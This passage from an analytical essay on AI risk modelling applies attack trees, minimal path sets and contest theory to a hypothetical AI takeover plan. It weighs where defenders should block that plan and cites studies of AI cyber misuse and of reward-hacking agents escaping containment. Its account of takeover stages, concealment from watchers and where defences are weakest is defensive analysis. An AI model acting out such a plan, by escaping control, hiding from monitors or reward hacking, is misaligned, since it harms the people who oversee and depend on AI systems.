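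Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, study people who use AI to commit cyberattacks. They model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. They divide an attempt into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that lists 14 things attackers try to achieve, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Every tactic in the model is therefore necessary, and the attack is one long AND node:

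P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂) × …

Here s₁ means success at the first tactic, and so on. Each term is conditional on the earlier successes, as in Carlsmith's calculation, so multiplying the terms does not require the successes to be independent.

Murray and colleagues also allow for a common cause. The chances at different steps depend on an AI model's scores on two public tests of hacking ability, so a better score can raise several of them at once. Within a tactic, they combine techniques with an AND, an OR or a "choice", where any technique would be enough but the attacker can try only one. Their OR rule treats the techniques as independent, so its result is too high if they tend to fail together.

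Because the model treats every tactic as necessary, it multiplies their probabilities, so a 50% increase in the chance of success at any step raises the total by 50%, however weak the other steps are. Under the minimum rule, only an improvement at the weakest step would raise the total. The model also makes success look less likely than it is, because an attacker who fails at one tactic can't reach the target another way. Murray and colleagues do not model how defenders might respond to AI-assisted attacks, which makes success look more likely than it is. They estimate that the AI available in late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, and a language model simulating experts supplied the other estimates.

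Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a model around the Hugging Face incident. An agent causes an outside incident only if five things all happen: it takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes containment, gains usable access, keeps that access long enough to act, and avoids detection. The researchers multiply the five probabilities. They simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of security measures:

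| Security measures | Runs that led to an incident |
|---|---|
| All weak | 2.5% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% |
| All four strong (isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation) | 0.3% |

The agent's capability is a common cause that affects all four stages other than avoiding detection. In the published equations, raising capability from 0.3 to 0.9 on the model's scale makes each of these stages a little less than twice as likely when security is weak and the other inputs are at their averages. The incident becomes 11 times as likely, rising from about 0.5% to 5.7%.

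In the simulation itself, the common cause matters much less. Setting every input to its average gives 2.1%, not far below the 2.5% from the simulated runs. Ozer and colleagues assumed that capability usually stays near the middle of its range, so it seldom differs enough between runs for the common cause to have much effect. An analyst who was less sure of the agent's capability would get a bigger effect.

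The four security measures vary independently in the model, but Ozer and colleagues warn that one misconfiguration could weaken several at once. A 5% chance of a mistake that turned all four strong measures into weak ones would raise the 0.3% to about 0.4%. The model's runs are also independent. At 2.5% each, about 30 of 1,200 agents would cause an incident, whereas more than half of the real agents took part after sharing what they had found.

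Ozer and colleagues chose the numbers in their equations by judgement, so the percentages are not forecasts. The comparison between security measures is more reliable, because when they varied every number in the equations by up to 25%, in 300 different ways, strong measures throughout always gave the lowest risk and weak measures the highest.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. AI abilities tend to improve together, so an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. But the 15 leaves of the takeover tree form 105 pairs, and there is almost no data on any of them, so modelling every pair could add more uncertainty than it removes. Estimating each leaf twice, once for a strong system and once for a weak one, takes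 only 30 numbers and captures at least the most obvious connection.

The paper adds that most models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although both sides adapt. Many also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be closer to a lower limit on the risk than to a best estimate.

It recommends building several models with different structures and comparing them. Even if the models give different estimates of a risk, they may show that the same precaution would reduce it most. The takeover example shows that this isn't always so. If everything is independent, halving the chance that cyber access works cuts the plan's chance of success from 1.1% to 0.3%, while halving the chance that persuasion works cuts it only to 0.5%. If one common cause decides everything, halving the chance for cyber access leaves the plan's chance at 20%, while halving the chance for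 persuasion cuts it to 10%.

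## Choosing where to block the plan

A defender's problem is the attacker's problem turned round. People have to close every route to stop an AI system at a best-shot stage, but only one to stop it at a weakest-link stage. Take the invented chances from before: 0.3 for money, 0.5 for cyber access and 0.2 for persuasion, all independent. Closing cyber access at a best-shot stage cuts the system's chance of success from 0.72 to

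1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44.

At a weakest-link stage, the same measure cuts the chance from 0.03 to zero.

### Minimal blocks

A minimal block is a set of failures that stops every version of the plan and, like a minimal attack, contains no unnecessary members. Safety engineers call this a minimal path set, which *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) defines as a minimal set of components that keep the whole system running as long as they work.

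An attack succeeds if all its members succeed, so a block has to contain at least one member of every minimal attack. The earlier fragment of the plan, in which a system needs computing power and labour while staying hidden, has two minimal attacks, {M, H} and {C, P, H}. Taking one member from each, and dropping any set that contains a smaller one, leaves three minimal blocks:

- {H}: people expose the system.
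- {M, C}: people close money and cyber access.
- {M, P}: people close money and persuasion.

A partial block can still help. Ignoring concealment, the plan fragment has a 37% chance of success. Blocking only the money route cuts this to 10%, because the system then needs both cyber access and persuasion. Blocking only cyber access or only persuasion cuts it to 30%.

There may be more ways to block a plan than to carry it out. *BFL* (2022), a paper on the logic of fault trees, gives an example of an accident with two minimal causes, each a pair of events, with no event in common. Preventing the accident requires preventing at least one event from each pair, so there are four minimal ways to do it.

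*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) uses the same method to work out what a secure communication protocol has to rely on. In one example, a party proves its identity by signing a random number. An impostor could steal that party's secret key and forge the signature, or wait for the same number to come up twice and replay an old signature. A third attack uses the stolen keys of both parties, but it needs no separate defence because protecting the first party's key already stops it. Similarly, a defender can ignore {M, P, H} because anything that stops {M, H} stops it too.

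Closing any one of the three routes everywhere would stop today's plan, because holding control requires all three. But nobody can stop every AI system from ever earning money, so closing a route at a particular stage is more realistic. The next table lists the minimal blocks if the system has to succeed separately at each stage.

| Stage | Pattern today | Minimal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Running outside the developer's control | C or P | {C, P} |
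| Obtaining funds and computing power | M or C or P | {M, C, P} |
| Obtaining labour | M or P | {M, P} |
| Controlling institutions and physical systems | P and (M or C) | {P}, {M, C} |
| Holding control against correction | M and C and P | {M}, {C}, {P} |

There are 24 minimal attacks and only eight minimal blocks. All 24 attacks need eight successes, so it doesn't help to follow *How hard can it be?* (2024), a study of attack trees for real hacking campaigns, which advises defenders to treat the minimal attacks with the fewest steps as the main threats. But the blocks differ in size, and the four with a single member all belong to the last two stages.

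The need for concealment adds four more one-member blocks, because exposing the system at any of the first four stages would stop the plan. These are the only small blocks available early, and they work only if whoever finds out is able and willing to act.

### Early measures or late ones

Guarding the weakest-link stages is more effective than guarding the best-shot stages. In the earlier example with three best-shot stages and one weakest-link stage, the plan has a 1.1% chance of success. Halving the system's chance with any one route at the weakest-link stage cuts that to 0.56%, while closing cyber access completely at one of the best-shot stages only cuts it to 0.68%. If one common cause decides everything, closing cyber access at all three best-shot stages doesn't lower the chance at all, because money works whenever persuasion does.

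However, the weakest-link stages come late, and if the defences fail there, the takeover has succeeded and cannot be reversed. People can still learn from an early failure. Suppose that each attempt has a 50% chance of getting past the early defences and then a 10% chance of getting past the late ones. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of a takeover is 40%. If people notice the first time an attempt gets past the early defences, and repair them so that only 10% of later attempts do, the chance falls to 17%. Even a successful late defence may do serious damage, since by then the system controls institutions and people may have to shut down infrastructure they need.

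A late block may also stop working without anyone attacking it. With the invented numbers, the stage of controlling institutions would today have a 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 chance of success, and closing persuasion would cut that to zero. If automated armies turned this into a best-shot stage, the chance would be 0.72, and closing persuasion would only reduce it to 0.65. The block could also stop working if the system could convert one route into another, for example by paying someone to do its persuading.

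People could try to preserve a requirement in the attacker's plan by keeping some essential military and industrial jobs in human hands, or by buying automated systems from several independent developers. Both measures would reduce efficiency somewhat, and competitors who refused to take them would gain an advantage.

The attacker can also switch branches. García-Alonso, Levine and Smith (2005) model a conflict between an incumbent, such as a government, and challengers with fewer resources. The challengers can win by attacking in a way the incumbent has not prepared for, because its past investments have locked it into other defences. At a best-shot stage, a system whose break-ins fail can try using money instead. At a weakest-link stage it has no other branch to switch to, but it might find a plan that avoids the stage, such as the short one Soares imagines.

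The next table compares several measures in the four-stage example. The last column shows what would happen if the weakest-link stage became a best-shot stage.

| Measure | Plan's chance, last stage weakest-link | Plan's chance, last stage best-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 27% |
| Close persuasion at the last stage | 0 | 24% |
| Close cyber access at the first three stages | 0.26% | 6% |
| Cut every route's chance by a fifth at every stage | 0.36% | 14% |

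Closing off persuasion at the last stage is the best measure if the analyst is right about that stage and the worst if not. The broad measure in the last row is not the best in either column, but it cuts the risk by about half or more in both. An analyst who is unsure about the structure therefore has good reason to spend something on broad measures, even if they think the weakest-link verdict is probably correct.

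Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, make a similar case in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They think a powerful rogue AI could be a new kind of adversary that might be impossible to deter. They warn that dealing with a series of isolated threats can give a false impression of safety. Defence programmes are also slow to change. For example, work on the first of a new class of American submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century.

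Their examples of broader protection include a distributed system for responding quickly to chemical or biological attacks, similar to civil defence. But they doubt such measures will be enough. Governments dislike paying for protection against threats that may never appear, safeguards on AI models break easily, and no country can control what others release. They proposed these measures mainly against people who use AI to build weapons, so the measures would cover only part of a takeover plan.

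The first money seems best spent on early detection. It can block the plan on its own, it comes while people can still recover, and it works against any route the watchers cover.

### Contests in which one side must win everywhere

The calculations so far treat the attacker's chances as fixed, but each side would respond to the other. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. With many fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero, even if each front is easier to defend than to attack. The defender sometimes surrenders without any effort.

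Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the assumptions. The two sides choose how much to spend at each of *n* points, at the same time and without seeing each other's choices. The defender values holding all the points at v_D, and the attacker values winning at least one at v_A. In Clark and Konrad's version, each point is a lottery. If the defender spends x_D there and the attacker x_A, the defender holds it with probability

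x_D / (x_A + x_D).

If v_D is at least (n − 1) times v_A, both sides spend something at every point, in proportion to how much they value winning. The defender then holds all *n* points with probability

(v_D / (v_A + v_D))ⁿ.

A defender who cares five times as much as the attacker would hold any one of four points 83% of the time, but all four only 48% of the time. If v_D is below the threshold, the defender gives up at every point with probability 1 − v_D/((n − 1)v_A), where v_D and v_A are the defender's and attacker's stakes and n is the number of points. With three points and equal stakes, this probability is 50%.

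Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, assume no luck, so whoever spends more at a point wins it. Each side then has to be unpredictable. The attacker picks at most one point at random and spends a random amount there, while the defender spends random amounts at every point or nothing anywhere. The defender can spend a lot at all the points or little at all of them, so attacking a second point adds cost without improving the attacker's chances. With three points and equal stakes, the defender spends nothing two-thirds of the time.

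The same theorem applies at a weakest-link stage with the players exchanged, because the AI system now has to win everywhere, as people do at a best-shot stage. With equal stakes and three routes, the system gives up two-thirds of the time. People would guard one route, chosen at random, and keep their choice secret.

Kovenock and Roberson's theorem also covers mixtures of the two. They measure the "exposure" of the side that has to win everywhere. Each point that it must win adds 1, and each group of *n* points of which it must win at least one adds 1/n. For the AI system's five-stage plan, the exposure today is

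1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 + (1 + 1/2) + 3 ≈ 5.8.

If the two sides have equal stakes and need equal resources for the same effort, the system should abandon the plan about 83% of the time, and its expected gain is zero. But in the model, needing fewer resources has the same effect as having a higher stake. If the same effort took the system a tenth of the resources it takes people, the system would have the advantage, and people would not defend at all about 42% of the time.

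The theorem also determines how often people should defend each stage when they defend at all. The second column of percentages assumes that machines have turned labour and both later stages into best-shot stages.

| Stage | Share of defence today | Share after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Running outside the developer's control | 9% | 27% |
| Obtaining funds and computing power | 6% | 18% |
| Obtaining labour | 9% | 18% |
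| Controlling institutions and physical systems | 26% | 18% |
| Holding control against correction | 51% | 18% |

Today the first three stages get about 23% of the effort, and after automation they would get 64%. Effort also shifts toward the earlier stages if the system must stay hidden at each of the first four. With that added requirement, today's exposure rises to 9.8 and about 41% of the effort goes into detection.

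I trust the direction of these results more than the percentages. The model has one round, in which neither side sees what the other is doing, whereas a real plan takes time and people can respond to what they see. The model also ignores the harm done by a plan that fails at the last stage. Both omissions make early defence look less valuable than it is.

Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students at Purdue University play both versions with four points. In the version where the higher spender always won, attackers attacked at most one point in 81% to 89% of rounds, as predicted. In the lottery version, the theory predicted attacks on all four, but attackers chose at most one in more than half of the rounds, perhaps because they needed only one success. Defenders followed the theory more closely. In the version where the higher spender always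 won, when the attacker's prize was high, they left every point undefended 30% of the time, compared with a prediction of 37.5%.

Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find the same concentration when the attacker wants to disconnect a network. The attacker chooses at random one minimal set of points whose loss would disconnect it, and strikes those. Defenders should therefore be wary of concluding that most points are safe because they have seen no attacks there.

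### Many separate defenders

Many organizations share the work of defending against an AI takeover. Banks watch for suspicious payments, cloud providers check who rents their computers, online platforms look for manipulation, and laboratories screen orders for dangerous materials. Each pays for its own precautions, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

Varian analyses this problem for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. Suppose a bank and a cloud provider share a defence that holds with probability 1 − e^(−F), where F is the effective effort. The bank values success at 8 and the provider at 4, and a unit of effort costs either of them 1. Acting alone, the bank would stop at ln 8 ≈ 2.1 units and the provider at ln 4 ≈ 1.4, because more effort would no longer be worth its cost.

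| How efforts combine | Who works | Chance of holding if each acts alone | Chance at the best joint level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The bank; the provider free-rides | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Weakest link | Both, at the provider's level | 75% | 83.3% |
| Best shot | The bank; the provider free-rides | 87.5% | 91.7% |

Under the total-effort and best-shot rules, the defender with the most to gain relative to its cost makes all the effort. Under the weakest-link rule nobody can free-ride, because a defender that does less lowers the result for itself too. The defender with the least to gain relative to its cost determines the outcome, so the bank has no reason to do more than the provider. Both could also settle at a lower level of effort, or even none, if each expects the other to do little.

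Each of the three rules applies to some defenses. Banks' customer checks follow the weakest-link rule, because an AI system that needs one account can look for the least careful bank. Progress in shared research depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Warnings follow the best-shot rule, because one cloud provider that notices an escaped system and tells everyone may be enough.

The defenders' rule is therefore the reverse of the attacker's. At a weakest-link stage, the AI system needs every route to stay open, so the banks, providers and platforms guarding the routes need to close only one. This makes blocking the plan a best-shot problem for them. The stage is the easiest to block, but it is also where each defender is most tempted to leave the job to someone else. Early detection has the same drawback. A government can deal with this by making one organisation responsible and paying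 it, because duplicated effort is mostly wasted under the best-shot rule.

The weakest-link rule needs a different remedy. Adding defenders weakens the defence if they differ, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds precautions burdensome. If each of 20 banks independently has a 95% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is only 36%. Varian recommends a standard of due care, with liability only for those who fall below it. In the example, a standard of about 1.8 units would raise the chance that the defence holds from 75% to 83.3%, the level that is best for the group as a whole. He shows that strict liability, under which one party compensates the others for any failure however careful it was, doesn't solve the problem. A party that expects full compensation has little reason to take care, and its neglect alone can make the defence fail.

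Such liability works only if there is still someone to sue and a court to enforce the judgment. A takeover might leave neither, so regulators would have to inspect defenders and penalise carelessness before anything went wrong.

Separate defenders can do too much as well as too little. Kovenock and Roberson describe a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which an attacker sees how well each member of a network has protected itself before choosing where to strike. The members spend too much in total. A bank with better checks, for example, may just divert the attacker to another bank, which helps the first bank but not the group.

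### Experiments on free riding

In 1989, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested whether people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Participants contributed to a public good under each of the three rules, taking turns in one version and submitting simultaneous sealed bids in the other. The results strongly confirmed the predictions when participants took turns. With sealed bids, coordination was harder and participants got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

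Taking turns can weaken the defense under the total-effort rule, because whoever goes first can do nothing and leave the work to the next. If the bank in the example publicly commits to no effort, the provider will supply its 1.4 units, and the chance of holding falls from 87.5% to 75%. The bank still comes out ahead because it has spent no effort. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports a two-person experiment on this theory of Varian's. Total contributions were lower when people took turns, but those who went second sometimes punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest, which discouraged free-riding. Under the weakest-link rule, going first helps because it shows the others what level to match. Publishing each bank's standards may therefore improve customer checks, while publishing each company's research budget might reduce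 total research spending.

All these cases assume that defenders know what their efforts achieve. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested what happens when nobody knows how much is enough in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each 20 tokens. Everyone in a group lost €15 unless the group reached a threshold. The weakest-link rule required every member to contribute the necessary number of tokens, while the total-effort rule counted only the group's sum. Students could make non-binding pledges before contributing.

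| Threshold, per person | Weakest link: chance of success | Total effort: chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Somewhere from 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Somewhere from 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

Average contributions hardly changed when the threshold became uncertain. The weakest-link groups failed because a few people contributed nothing (5% with the widest range) and nobody else could make up for them. The differences under the total-effort rule were not statistically significant, but earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg found a drop from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their students did better because they mostly kept their pledges.

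With a known threshold, 30% of weakest-link groups would have succeeded without pledges, compared with 90% with them. With the widest range, pledges raised the chance of success only from 2% to 15%.

Defenders against an AI takeover face the uncertain version, since no bank or cloud provider knows how good its checks have to be. A common standard would give them a number to coordinate on, but it has to be high enough. With the widest range of possible thresholds, all ten students would have succeeded 55% of the time if each had met a standard of 15 tokens. A standard of 20 would have guaranteed success and cost each student €6, well below the €15 each stood to lose.
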